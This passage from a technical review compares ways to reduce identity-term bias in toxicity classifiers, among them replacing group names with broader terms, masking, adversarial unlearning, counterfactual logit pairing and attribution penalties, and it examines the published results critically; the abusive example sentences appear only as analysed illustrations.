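This example assumes that each of the 8,000 invented mentions is a separate comment, and that 100 of them name Muslims. If 20 comments contain "mosque" and 16 of those also name Muslims, the two occur together 64 times as often as expected by chance, which gives 6.0 bits. That is nearly as much as the 6.3 bits in "Muslim" itself, and more than the 4.0 bits in "religious group". Replacing "Muslim" with the broader term therefore achieves very little in a comment that also mentions a mosque.

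An anonymisation program would replace "mosque" too. *C-sanitized* replaces any word whose pointwise mutual information with the protected term reaches a chosen fraction of that term's information content. *Toward sensitive document release with privacy guarantees* (2017) lets the user set this limit with a term instead of a number. If the limit is "religious group", nothing left in the text may reveal more about "Muslim" than "religious group" would. "Mosque" might then become "place of worship".

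Clues spread across several words are harder to remove. "Fasting", "Friday" and "prayers" can together reveal a lot about someone's religion, even though each reveals little alone. Sánchez and Batet show that finding the best replacements for every combination of words is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently for long texts. Removing these clues also removes some of the comment's meaning. Replacing "mosque" with "building" in "They should burn down every mosque" turns a threat against Muslims into a statement that is not obviously aimed at anyone.

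Anonymisation has to withstand a reader who is trying to identify someone. A toxicity classifier is not built to identify anyone, but training reinforces its use of any pattern that predicts the label. A clue like "mosque" therefore causes bias if comments containing it are toxic more often than others, which is likely if comments about Muslims are also toxic more often.

Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, provide evidence that models can fall back on such patterns. They weighted some training examples more than others, without replacing any words, to weaken the links between thousands of individual words and the labels. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another or whether two questions are duplicates. Training on the reweighted data made them somewhat less biased, but strong evidence of the original bias remained, even in models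 that had learned from no other text. The reweighting had also strengthened the links between labels and pairs of adjacent words. Term generalisation goes further by removing the word altogether, but the classifier can still use the phrases around it.

Large language models are particularly good at using context. *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (2025) tested methods that randomly replace words to protect privacy and found that language models can infer the original meaning from the remaining text. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) warns that people often overestimate how much such replacements hide. These papers show that a modern model could work out the missing group, but neither concerns toxicity, so they don't show that a classifier would use the group to score the comment.

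### "Person" has associations of its own

A broad word also has associations from how people have used it. The best evidence concerns gender. *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men* (Bailey, Williams and Cimpian, 2022) used word embeddings built from more than 630 billion words of web text to compare 30 words for people, such as "person" and "humanity", with 38 words for women and 36 for men. On average, writers used the words for people in contexts more similar to those of the words for men than to those of the words for women.

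The difference was 0.017 on a scale where 1 means identical use. Relative to the variation between words, this is a medium-sized effect (0.47 standard deviations), but much smaller than the association of science with men and the arts with women (1.24). Bailey and colleagues found the same pattern when they used a second kind of embedding (GloVe), when they analyzed medical texts, and when they left out words such as "he" that English speakers sometimes use for anyone. Badjatiya and colleagues also used GloVe embeddings as the starting point for their classifier.

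Readers seem to make the same association. Bailey and colleagues review experiments in which participants described more men than women when asked to think of a person, and more often chose men to represent humanity. *Crossing the Gender Binary* (2026), a study of novels, found that "person" and "people" remained neutral 52% of the time in one collection and 57% in another. When the words took on a gender, it was masculine about twice as often as feminine.

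"Man" and "woman" also tended to become "person" in different kinds of phrases. "Man" tended to change in phrases about people in general, such as "the first person who", while "woman" more often changed in phrases that sort someone into a type, such as "the type of person who". Replacing both words with "person" leaves these differences in the surrounding text.

Guilbeault and Desikan (2026), in *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, report what seems to be a more general version of this problem. In all 12 language models they examined, more abstract words and phrases had more masculine associations, although the correlation was weak (−0.17 on average between masculinity and concreteness). The study does not show that every step up a hierarchy makes a word more masculine, because it measures how easily people can perceive a thing, not how general the word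 for it is. Its raters often considered "animal" concrete, despite its generality, and "string theory" abstract. The result is therefore more relevant to the vague replacements near the top of WordNet, such as "cause", "entity" and "abstraction", than to "person".

Other evidence suggests that models don't all assume a person is male. *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) asked eight models in German to describe a person, using prompts that didn't suggest any stereotype. Four mostly described men and four mostly described women, with Claude describing women 93% of the time. Inventing a character is a different task from reading a comment, and developers may have trained some of these models to counteract a male default. Still, the result means that anyone making the replacement has to check what each model associates with "person".

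If "man" and "woman" both become "person", the masculine slant of "person" cannot make a toxicity classifier score two otherwise identical sentences differently. The more plausible harm is that the classifier misses sexist abuse. "People belong in the kitchen" has no obvious victim, and a reader or model that associates "people" mainly with men is even less likely to recognise it as an attack on women. Some current language models already fail to identify women as a protected group. No study appears to have measured how much the slant affects a toxicity classifier.

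### Comments that depend on the particular group

Two sentences form an asymmetric pair if they differ only in the group they name but should have different labels, such as "That's so gay" and "That's so straight." Replacing both group names with the same category makes the sentences identical, so a classifier cannot tell them apart, even with more data or a better model. If a collection contains the first sentence 40 times and the second 10 times, the best a classifier can do is flag all 50, including the 10 that should not be flagged.

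The calculation in bits doesn't measure this kind of loss because it leaves out each term's context. Even when two terms have the same toxic share overall, the choice between them can determine whether a particular sentence is abuse or a harmless remark.

Garg, Perot and colleagues expect asymmetric pairs to be more common among toxic comments. A comment that is abusive only because it repeats a stereotype about one group becomes harmless if it names most other groups instead. A harmless comment usually stays harmless whichever group it names. One exception they give is that "black power" is often acceptable, but "white power" is a racist slogan. A replacement such as "racial group" makes the two phrases identical.

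An experiment in the same paper gives a rough idea of how much these cases matter. It used a related correction that trains the model to give nearly the same score whichever listed group a comment names. Among toxic comments that named a group, the corrected model missed 83 that the original had caught. One of the researchers judged 27 of these, about a third, to be asymmetric. The corrected model also caught 20 that the original had missed, none of them asymmetric. So asymmetric pairs explain a substantial part of the loss, but most of it must have other causes. The original model may have caught some of the remaining 56 only because it treated group names as a sign of abuse.

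Slurs raise a different problem because they express an attitude as well as name a group. If a program replaces "queer" with "person" everywhere, an insult such as "get those queers out of here" loses its clearest evidence of hostility. But if the word stays, a classifier trained on such insults may still flag "I'm queer and happy" as abusive. Keeping hateful words off the replacement list, as Badjatiya and colleagues do, therefore preserves the evidence but leaves people who have reclaimed the word at risk of being flagged. Only context distinguishes the two uses, and a classifier can learn to use that context only if the word is still there.

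Stereotypes are often specific to one group. Replacing "Asians" with "People" in "Asians are bad at driving" turns a well-known stereotype into an everyday complaint. *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity* (Yoder, Ng et al., 2022) found that many of the words most typical of hate speech against a particular group refer to its history, to stereotypes about it or to current social movements.

They also trained classifiers on hate speech against one group and tested them on hate speech against others. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of hateful comments a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. F1 was often above 70 when the training and test comments attacked the same group, and below 40 when they attacked different groups. Part of this drop may occur because the classifiers had learned the group names, which were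 still in the comments, so the drop does not prove that the rest of the language is that different.

Classifiers behaved most similarly when their training comments attacked groups on the same identity axis, such as religion or race. They did particularly badly when trained on attacks on race or religion and tested on attacks on gender or sexuality. The targeted group's power in society made less difference. This supports replacing "Muslim" with "religious group" rather than "person", because "religious group" keeps the identity axis, the distinction that matters most to the language of abuse.

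Even a well-chosen category loses information when one comment mentions two groups that belong to it. "Christians are welcome here but Muslims are not" becomes "Religious groups are welcome here but religious groups are not", which is a contradiction. "Muslims attacked Christians" and "Christians attacked Muslims" become identical. A developer could number the replacements within each comment, as in "religious group 1" and "religious group 2". This would keep the contrast but still hide which group the writer wants to exclude.

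Finally, a developer who keeps only the rewritten comments can no longer check the results by group. In the invented example, the developer would see only the merged figure of 25%, not the original shares, which ranged from 5% to 60%. Checking is still necessary because error rates can differ between groups even when sentences that become identical after the replacement get equal scores. Comments about Muslims may contain more words like "mosque" or "terrorism" than comments about Buddhists, and the classifier may treat those words as signs of abuse. The developer can easily avoid this loss by storing the original comments, or a record of the groups they name, and using them only for checking.

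### Are identities interchangeable?

In *Identities are not Interchangeable*, Wang (2025) argues more broadly against treating social groups as instances of one general category. Machine learning fairness researchers often define a method for some attribute *A*, "e.g., race or gender", as though the choice of attribute made no difference. Wang argues that it often does, and that anyone who applies a method designed for one identity axis to another should have to justify it.

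One of Wang's examples is a widely used test of stereotypes in language models. Its makers collected 16 stereotypes, such as the claim that women should not work in science and technology, and combined each one with every group on their list. The test therefore counts "Asians should not be in the STEM fields" as a stereotype, although the usual stereotype about Asians is closer to the opposite. The combinations made the test larger, but some of the new sentences did not measure stereotyping.

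Whether a remark is harmful can also depend on the specific group it names, which the replacement removes. Calling a Black person "articulate" can be a veiled insult because it implies surprise, but the same remark to a member of another disadvantaged group may be an ordinary compliment. Saying that Asians are good at mathematics reinforces a stereotype that can harm them, while saying it of women does not. Groups also differ in how they relate to their category. Counting a multiracial person under two races may be informative, but counting a non-binary person as both a man and a woman could be harmful. A category such as disability covers people who may have little in common, so an average for the whole category can hide harm to some of them.

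Wang does not claim that every group needs its own method. Shared methods often work well, for instance in measuring differences in pay, and they can draw attention to groups researchers have neglected, such as disabled people. The necessary detail depends on the purpose. A result for one axis or an average over several may be enough to show that a supposedly fair system discriminates. An investigator needs separate results for the groups the law protects to find out whether the system breaks the law.

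That last point suggests a defence of term generalisation, because a classifier may need less detail than an audit. The replacement limits only what the classifier receives, so the people who check its decisions can still use the original comments to study each group separately. A classifier can recognise an insult like "idiot" without knowing whether it refers to a Sikh or a Hindu.

Results from anonymisation give this reply some support. *Textwash* (2022), a program that removes identifying details from text, reduced a classifier's performance at judging whether film reviews were positive by less than 1%. But the paper notes that this task may depend less on such details than others do. Which group a text mentions often matters in detecting hate speech but rarely in judging a film review, and Wang cites research in which detectors designed for particular groups or axes did better than generic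 ones.

The reply therefore works for text that would be abusive whichever group it targeted, but not for "That's so gay", slogans such as "white power" or stereotypes about a single group. A developer could leave the original word in place in phrases known to depend on it. Those phrases would then lose the guarantee of equal scores, and somebody would have to decide which phrases qualify and update the list as usage changes.

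## Removing the specific group inside the model and keeping its category

Replacing "Muslim" with a broader term still leaves clues such as "mosque" in the text. Schäfer and colleagues instead keep the text unchanged and try to remove the specific group from the model's internal representation of the comment, where one correction could in principle apply to every clue. The correction uses the three levels of their label set: any group, class (such as religion) and specific group.

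### How the model learns or unlearns a level

The model consists of an encoder and four classifiers. The encoder, a transformer called BERT, turns each comment into a list of numbers called the representation, which all four classifiers take as input. One classifier predicts whether the comment is toxic, and the other three each predict one level of the hierarchy.

Training normally changes the encoder to reduce the classifiers' errors. Adversarial correction reverses this for a chosen classifier, called the adversary. The adversary learns to predict the group, while the encoder changes to make that prediction worse. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) describes a simple way to do this, called gradient reversal, which passes the representation to the adversary unchanged but multiplies the training signal that returns to the encoder by −1.

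Schäfer and colleagues give each level its own weight, λ. The encoder's update rule is:

θ ← θ − μ × (*g*₀ − λ₁*g*₁ − λ₂*g*₂ − λ₃*g*₃)

θ is the encoder's adjustable numbers, and μ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Each *g* is a gradient, which measures how fast a classifier's error grows as θ increases. *g*₀ is the gradient for the toxicity classifier, and *g*₁, *g*₂ and *g*₃ are the gradients for the any-group, class and specific-group classifiers, respectively.

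If λ is negative, the two minus signs cancel and the encoder learns that level along with toxicity. If λ is positive, the encoder unlearns the level. If λ is zero, the classifier still trains but has no effect on the encoder, so it only measures what the representation contains.

Suppose that raising one number in the encoder would reduce the error for toxicity (*g*₀ = −0.4), for any group (*g*₁ = −0.2) and for the specific group (*g*₃ = −0.8). With λ₁ = −1 and λ₂ = 0, the result depends on λ₃:

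| λ₃ | Sum in brackets | Change to the number |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.4 | rises a lot |
| 0 | −0.6 | rises |
| 0.25 | −0.4 | rises a little less |
| 1 | +0.2 | falls |

In the last row, the encoder gives up something useful for detecting toxicity because it reveals too much about the group.

Learning the class while unlearning the group is like replacing "Muslim" with "member of a religious group". Unlearning even the fact that a comment names a group is closer to replacing "Muslim" with "person". Perfect unlearning would have the same drawback as replacement, because the toxicity classifier could no longer tell "That's so gay" from "That's so straight". In practice, the weights only push the encoder toward unlearning the group, so two such sentences may still get different scores.

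### How much group information remains

Schäfer and colleagues trained their models on 100,000 comments from CivilComments and tested them on 42,870 others. The table shows F1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two columns are averages over the 5 classes and the 24 groups, so a rare group counts as much as a common one.

| Encoder training, besides toxicity | Toxicity | Any group | Class | Specific group |
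|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Nothing, with associated words masked | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Unlearns specific group | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Learns any group | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Learns any group and class | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Learns all three levels | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.38 |
| Learns any group and class, unlearns specific group | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.24 |
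| Learns any group, unlearns class and specific group | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.08 |

Toxicity F1 stays at 0.63 or 0.64 in every row except the one with masking, so the correction barely lowers performance on this test. The test also can't show much benefit because, as Schäfer and colleagues point out, its comments have the same skew as the training data, so relying on group names still improves the score.

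The last two rows contain their main result about the hierarchy. When the encoder unlearns the class as well as the group, F1 for the specific group falls from 0.24 to 0.08, which they take as a more thorough correction. Most of that fall comes from no longer teaching the encoder the class, which had raised the group score. An encoder that learns only whether a group is named, with no adversary, already scores 0.10. The adversaries account for the further drop to 0.08, which is still slightly above the uncorrected baseline's 0.07.

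Keeping the class while removing the group is harder. When the model is taught the class, adding the adversary lowers the group score only from 0.27 to 0.24. A much stronger adversary (λ₃ = 3) lowers it to 0.10, but F1 then falls to 0.67 for the class and 0.61 for toxicity. The two goals conflict because much of what identifies a comment as being about religion also identifies which religion it is about.

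The low scores are difficult to interpret. About 42% of the comments in the development data name a group, and at that rate a classifier that answered "yes" to every comment would get an F1 of 0.59, the same as the baseline. Answering "yes" for all 24 groups would give an average F1 of about 0.04, judging by how often each group appears in the test set. The baseline's 0.07 is therefore weak evidence for Schäfer and colleagues' conclusion that ordinary training fills the representation with group information. It could also mean that the measuring classifiers had learned very little. Schäfer and colleagues list separate learning rates for the encoder and the classifiers as future work, so both presumably trained at the very small rates that suit BERT.

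F1 also depends on how readily a classifier answers "yes". One that always answers "no" scores zero, however much information the representation contains.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed that a representation can still contain demographic information when an adversary fails to detect it. They trained encoders on tweets while an adversary tried to predict the author's race, gender or age from the representation. The adversary's accuracy ended up at about 50%, the rate for guessing. They then froze each encoder and trained a new classifier of the same design on its output, which was right 56% to 63% of the time. In the 56% case, accuracy had been 64.5% without adversarial training, so the training had removed only some of the information. An encoder learns to hide the attribute from the particular adversary it trains against,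 and a new one can find patterns that the first missed or stopped detecting.

These networks were smaller than BERT, and the attributes belonged to authors rather than to groups named in the text. The warning still applies because Schäfer and colleagues take their scores for unlearned levels from the adversaries themselves. Training new classifiers on the finished encoders would be a better test.

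### Does unlearning make the errors more equal?

Schäfer and colleagues report F1 for comments about each group but not false positive rates, so their results don't show whether the corrected model flags harmless comments about Muslims or gay people less often. In one of their examples, the baseline flagged the harmless comment "And I bet Donnie has a black friend, too", mostly because of the word "black", and the corrected model did not. But they chose their examples to illustrate errors that the correction fixed.

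Evidence from other adversaries is mixed. *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* used gradient reversal to remove signs of African American English from a tweet classifier. Accuracy at recognising the dialect fell from 83% to below 35% in most cases. But the model wrongly labelled 8.9% of tweets in that dialect as abusive, the same as before, compared with about 4.5% of other tweets. Gradient reversal helped only when the training data had the same mix of labels for both dialects. The error rate then fell from 10.7% to 8.6% for tweets in the dialect and rose from 4.9% to 5.9% for other tweets, so the gap narrowed partly because the model made more errors on the other tweets.

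*Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert, 2026) measures how well the words that most influence a hate speech model match the words that human raters gave as their reasons. An adversary for the target group reduced the gap in this match between the best and worst of eight groups from 0.058 to 0.036. In a fuller version of the model, increasing the adversary's weight from 0.1 to 1 reduced the gap from 0.048 to 0.024 and lowered F1 by only 0.004. The effect on F1 is less certain than this suggests, because the paper gives two different scores for the uncorrected RoBERTa model, 0.691 and 0.724. A smaller gap in explanations also does not necessarily mean a smaller gap in false positives.

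### The test without religion

A classifier that relies less on particular groups should cope better with groups it has never encountered. To test this, Schäfer and colleagues removed every comment about religion from the training data and retrained the models. They then measured toxicity F1 on the test comments, 7,514 of which mention a religious group:

| Encoder training, besides toxicity | All comments | Not about religion | About religion |
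|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Nothing, with associated words masked | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Unlearns any group | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Unlearns specific group | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Learns any group and class, unlearns specific group | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Learns any group, unlearns class and specific group | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

Schäfer and colleagues conclude that their correction improves toxicity detection for new groups. But they trained each model only once, and the gains of 0.01 and 0.02 are too small to establish an improvement from single runs. They acknowledge this limitation, but say they base their conclusions on substantial differences.

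A gap of this size can easily arise from training the same model twice with different random seeds, which set the starting values and the order of the examples. Ramponi and Tonelli (2022), in *Features or Spurious Artifacts*, trained BERT three times on each of four hate speech datasets. The standard deviation of F1 for the uncorrected models was between 0.003 and 0.014, depending on the training and test data. Their datasets were smaller, which may have made the runs less stable. But Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Your fairness may vary*, found that results for particular topics are unstable on CivilComments too. They measured the difference in error rates between, for example, comments that mention religion and comments that don't. Changing only the seed shifted this measure by up to 0.05, while overall balanced accuracy stayed fairly steady.

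All three corrected models beat the baseline, but all three comparisons use the same baseline run, so an unlucky baseline run would make every correction look good. Schäfer and colleagues also tried several weights for each kind of correction and picked the best using results on the test set, which gives the corrected models a small advantage.

The number of comments involved is also small. If the comments about religion are toxic at the development data's average rate, about 850 of them are toxic, and detecting 15 more would raise F1 by about 0.01.

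Leaving religion out of training seems to have lowered the baseline's F1 by only a few hundredths, so there was also little for the correction to fix. With religion included, the baseline's F1 was 0.60 for comments about Christians, 0.59 for those about Muslims and 0.62 for those about Jews.

Even at face value, the figures don't support using the hierarchy. The model that only unlearns the specific group has the highest score on religion and matches the baseline overall. The two hierarchical models gain 0.01 on religion but lose 0.02 or 0.03 on everything else.

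The score drops more for the encoder that unlearns whether any group is named, to 0.58 on the comments that aren't about religion, compared with 0.65 for the baseline. Schäfer and colleagues take this as a reason to keep some information about the target. They may be right, but the same correction lowered the score by only 0.01 when the training data included religion, so the larger drop could also come from a single bad run.

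### The masking baseline and other datasets

The comparison with masking looks much more decisive, although the masking tested is a weak version of the method it represents. Toxicity F1 falls from 0.64 to 0.55, with especially large drops for comments about Muslims (0.59 to 0.39) and Asian people (0.53 to 0.30).

Ramponi and Tonelli ranked word fragments by how strongly they were associated with hate speech. Two annotators then went through the top 200 and separated harmless identity terms such as "muslim" from words such as "stupid" and "kill", which a classifier should react to. Ramponi and Tonelli replaced only the harmless terms with a special token. F1 fell by at most 0.021 on test posts from the same platform as the training data and rose slightly on Reddit.

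Schäfer and colleagues replaced the manual check with a fixed cutoff. They call the result masking, but they write in their limitations section that they used only the removal method, which deletes the words. Their version may well have deleted useful evidence of abuse along with the group names. The drop of 0.09 is therefore weak evidence about careful masking, and even weaker evidence about replacing a name with a broader term, which they did not test.

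Schäfer and colleagues also tested the models on nine other datasets of hateful or offensive text. The baseline's average F1 was 0.61, and the corrected models averaged 0.60 or 0.61, but results on some datasets changed more. On 40,000 tweets labelled for hostility towards Asian people, F1 fell from 0.22 to between 0.17 and 0.21, and on 600 political tweets it fell from 0.30 to between 0.21 and 0.24. On posts from a white supremacist forum, F1 rose from 0.63 to 0.67 with the model that unlearns the specific group. They suggest that the datasets differ in too many other ways, and share too few targets, for the correction to make a clear difference.

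Results for rare groups in CivilComments are just as uneven. On 280 comments about atheists, one hierarchical model raised F1 from 0.52 to 0.62 and the other lowered it to 0.48.

### Labels and access to training

Word replacement needs a list of terms and a hierarchy, while this method needs training comments labeled with the groups they mention. Such labels are expensive. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (Duchêne, Jamet and colleagues, 2023) reports that ten annotators, and sometimes more than 100, rated each comment for toxicity. Labeling identity groups required further annotation.

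Software could supply the labels instead, as it did for dialect in the tweet experiments, but the encoder would then unlearn whatever the software detects, including its mistakes. The labels also limit what the encoder can unlearn. For example, an adversary can't learn to recognise Sikhs in particular because they share the label "other religion".

In return, the labels cover references that a word list would miss, and the developer needs them only during training. The trained model takes ordinary comments, so nobody has to maintain a program that rewrites them.

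The method requires retraining the encoder, so anyone who uses a commercial moderation service and receives only its scores cannot use it. Changing which level to keep also requires retraining, whereas someone using word replacement without retraining can edit a table. A single pass through the 100,000 training comments took Schäfer, Heid and Klinger about 32 minutes on one graphics processor, but choosing the settings for all their models took about a month. *Hierarchical Detox* links to their code, so other researchers could repeat the religion test with several seeds and measure the false positive rates for each group.

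## Comparison with identity swapping and other corrections

Developers can also reduce bias by swapping group names, changing the mix of training examples or changing what the classifier is penalised for. Fillies, Wawerek and Paschke (2025), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Bias Mitigation Methods for Hate Speech Detection*, reviewed 83 publications and sorted the corrections into four families:

- **Text-oriented** methods change the wording of training comments or create new ones.
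- **Sample-oriented** methods change which comments the classifier trains on, how much each one counts, or its label.
- **Model-oriented** methods change the training procedure or the classifier's decisions. Adversarial correction belongs here.
- **Meta information-oriented** methods bring in outside data or use explanations of the classifier's decisions.

The taxonomy puts Badjatiya and colleagues' replacements in the same class as masking, with no separate place for broader terms. The differences are easier to see with a single comment. Suppose the training data contain "A Muslim runs the bakery on our street", labelled harmless:

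| Method | What the classifier trains on |
|---|---|
| Term generalisation | "A member of a religious group runs the bakery on our street", labelled harmless |
| Masking | "A (identity token) runs the bakery on our street", labelled harmless |
| Counterfactual data augmentation | The original and "A Sikh runs the bakery on our street", both labelled harmless |
| Substitution in place | Only "A Sikh runs the bakery on our street", labelled harmless |
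| Paired-output training | The original and its label, with a penalty if the Sikh version gets a different score |
| Added neutral examples | The original and other harmless comments, such as "The town has had a Muslim mayor since May" |
| Reweighting | The original, counted more than once |
| Attribution penalty | The original, with a penalty if the word "Muslim" influences the score |

A website that uses term generalisation or masking normally rewrites each new comment as well as the training data. The other six methods leave new comments unchanged.

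### Equal scores for swapped sentences

Garg, Perot and colleagues compared masking, counterfactual data augmentation and paired-output training. They measured bias with the counterfactual token fairness gap, which is the average change in a comment's score when another group name replaces the original:

gap(*x*) = average of |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)| over all swapped versions *x*′

Here *f* is the classifier's score, *x* the comment and *x*′ a swapped version. Four of their example sentences, which all scored 0.61 with masking, show how it works:

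| Sentence | No correction | Augmentation | Pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some people are gay | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| Some people are straight | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Some people are Jewish | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Some people are Muslim | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.14 |

Without a correction, replacing "gay" in the first sentence with each of the other three terms changes the score by 0.96, 0.70 and 0.52, an average gap of 0.73. The gap is still 0.65 with augmentation but falls to 0.003 with pairing.

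Augmentation does so little here because it only adds examples. Nothing in the training objective asks for equal scores. Paired-output training, which the paper calls counterfactual logit pairing, adds that request to the quantity that training tries to reduce:

Σ *J*(*f*(*x*), *y*) + λ Σ |*g*(*x*) − *g*(*x*′)|

*J* is the usual penalty for a score that doesn't match the label *y*. The second sum penalises the difference in logits between each comment and one randomly chosen swapped version, weighted by λ. The logit, *g* = log(*f* / (1 − *f*)), stretches the scale near 0 and 1. Scores of 0.98 and 0.02 have logits of about 3.9 and −3.9, so that pair would add 7.8λ. The swapped version needs no label, but the penalty is appropriate only if both versions deserve the same score.

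The experiment used about 160,000 Wikipedia comments and a convolutional network, with ten training runs per method. Of Dixon and colleagues' 50 identity terms, 35 were available to the corrections and 12 were held out to represent groups that a developer forgot. The other three were two-word phrases, used only in testing. The gaps come from short comments on a different forum. The last two columns give the average difference between two groups' error rates:

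| Correction | Gap, harmless comments, listed terms | Gap, harmless comments, held-out terms | Gap, toxic comments, listed terms | Difference in false positive rates | Difference in false negative rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.241 | 0.084 | 0.082 |
| Masking | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.000 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.155 | 0.065 | 0.083 |
| Pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.165 | 0.058 | 0.078 |
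| Pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.010 | 0.039 | 0.104 |
| Pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.004 | 0.041 | 0.112 |

Masking reduces the gap to zero for the listed terms by design but barely changes it for other terms. Strong pairing brings the gap for listed terms close to zero and slightly reduces it for held-out terms. Augmentation raised the gap on harmless template sentences from 0.180 to 0.226. All the methods had an overall AUC between 0.962 and 0.964, but masking and strong pairing made the classifier miss more toxic comments that name a group, and they widened the differences between groups in how often that happens.

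Pairing works partly by turning the group names into near-synonyms. The average similarity between their embeddings rose from 0.25 to 0.87, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Garg, Perot and colleagues also tried pairing only harmless comments, because asymmetric pairs should be rarer among them, but the gap for toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029. A classifier that represents "gay" and "straight" almost identically does so in every comment, including "That's so gay".

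### Penalising the word's influence

An attribution penalty leaves the names in the text and discourages the classifier from relying on them. Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, measured each word's influence with integrated gradients. This method starts from an uninformative input, changes it into the actual comment in 50 small steps, and adds up how much each word contributes to the change in score. The penalty for a comment is:

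Σ (*a*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ)²

*a*ᵢ is the attribution of word *i*, meaning its contribution to the score, and *t*ᵢ is the attribution the developer wants it to have. The target is zero for identity terms. For other words, the target is their actual attribution, so they add nothing to the penalty. Without the penalty, the classifier scored "I am gay" at 0.915 and "I am straight" at 0.085. With it, the scores were 0.141 and 0.144.

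Liu and Avci compared this with masking on the same split of Wikipedia comments that Badjatiya and colleagues used. To measure bias on template sentences, they used two sums over the identity terms *z*:

- False positive equality difference = Σ |FPR(*z*) − FPR|
- False negative equality difference = Σ |FNR(*z*) − FNR|

FPR(*z*) is the false positive rate for sentences containing the term *z*, and FPR is the rate for all the template sentences. FNR(*z*) and FNR are the corresponding false negative rates. If the overall false positive rate is 15% and three terms have rates of 30%, 10% and 5%, the first sum is 0.15 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.30.

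| Correction | F1, all comments | F1, comments naming a group | AUC, templates | False positive equality difference | False negative equality difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.728 | 0.692 | 0.885 | 2.77 | 3.51 |
| Masking | 0.607 | 0.528 | 0.930 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Attribution penalty | 0.752 | 0.697 | 0.952 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Penalty added after normal training | 0.720 | 0.660 | 0.925 | 0.00 | 0.19 |

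Zhang and colleagues point out that a classifier that gave every sentence the same score would also get zero on both sums, so the template AUC is a necessary check. On these figures the penalty is clearly better than masking, because it removes nearly all the measured bias without lowering F1. Liu and Avci acknowledge that it also makes the classifier ignore a group name when someone uses it as an insult, a weakness it shares with masking. Training with the penalty took 30 minutes instead of one, or six minutes with fewer attribution steps.

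### Why the cost of masking varies

Garg, Perot and colleagues found that masking had almost no effect on overall performance, while Liu and Avci found a large loss. Part of the difference comes from the choice of measure. Overall AUC can stay almost the same even when the classifier does worse on the few comments that name a group, whereas F1 depends heavily on how many of the relatively few toxic comments the classifier catches. In both experiments, masking made the classifier miss more toxic comments that name a group. In Liu and Avci's test, these misses rose from 5.7% to 8.1% of all comments naming a group.

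But AUC fell in Liu and Avci's experiment too, from 0.948 to 0.904, so the measure can't be the whole explanation. They argue that using a single token for every group removes useful information and makes the context harder to learn, but this doesn't fit all of their results. With masking, false positives fell from 1.1% to 0.8% of the comments naming a group, yet rose from 1.0% to 1.4% of all comments. They must therefore have risen among comments that name no group. Masking doesn't change those comments, so poor training seems a more likely cause than the loss of the names.

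The part-of-speech tags used by Badjatiya and colleagues are close to masking, and they barely changed AUC on the same Wikipedia data, which supports the same conclusion. Liu and Avci report a variance of up to 0.012 across five runs for their results on all comments. If that figure is literally a variance, the standard deviation is up to 0.11, nearly as large as the fall in overall F1. For comments naming a group, the maximum variance is only 0.001, so the loss there is much more certain.

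Two other papers help to separate the effect of masking from the quirks of a single experiment. Wadhwa, Bhambhani and colleagues (2022) used convolutional networks in *Fairness for Text Classification Tasks with Identity Information Data Augmentation Methods*. Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021) used BERT in *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*.

| Experiment | Test data | Measure | No correction | Masking |
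|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Avci | Wikipedia | AUC | 0.948 | 0.904 |
| Wadhwa and colleagues | Wikipedia | AUC | 0.959 | 0.956 |
| Wadhwa and colleagues | White supremacist forum | AUC | 0.828 | 0.813 |
| Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues | White supremacist forum | F1 | 0.785 | 0.709 |
| Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues | Gab, a social network | F1 | 0.733 | 0.712 |

Masking seems to hurt performance more when the task is to find hate speech, whose definition depends on the target, than when it is to find rude comments in general. On the forum, masking lowered the share of hateful posts that Wadhwa and colleagues' classifier caught from 84% to 73%, and raised the share of neutral posts it classified correctly from 67% to 75%. Some of that change comes from the classifier flagging fewer posts overall, which a different threshold could partly undo.

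The BERT results may exaggerate the drawbacks of masking. Masking the test sentences would have reduced the counterfactual gap to zero, but Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues report the same gap with and without masking on one of their two tests, for both datasets. They may have masked only the training posts, so the classifier had to score sentences containing names that were missing from its training.

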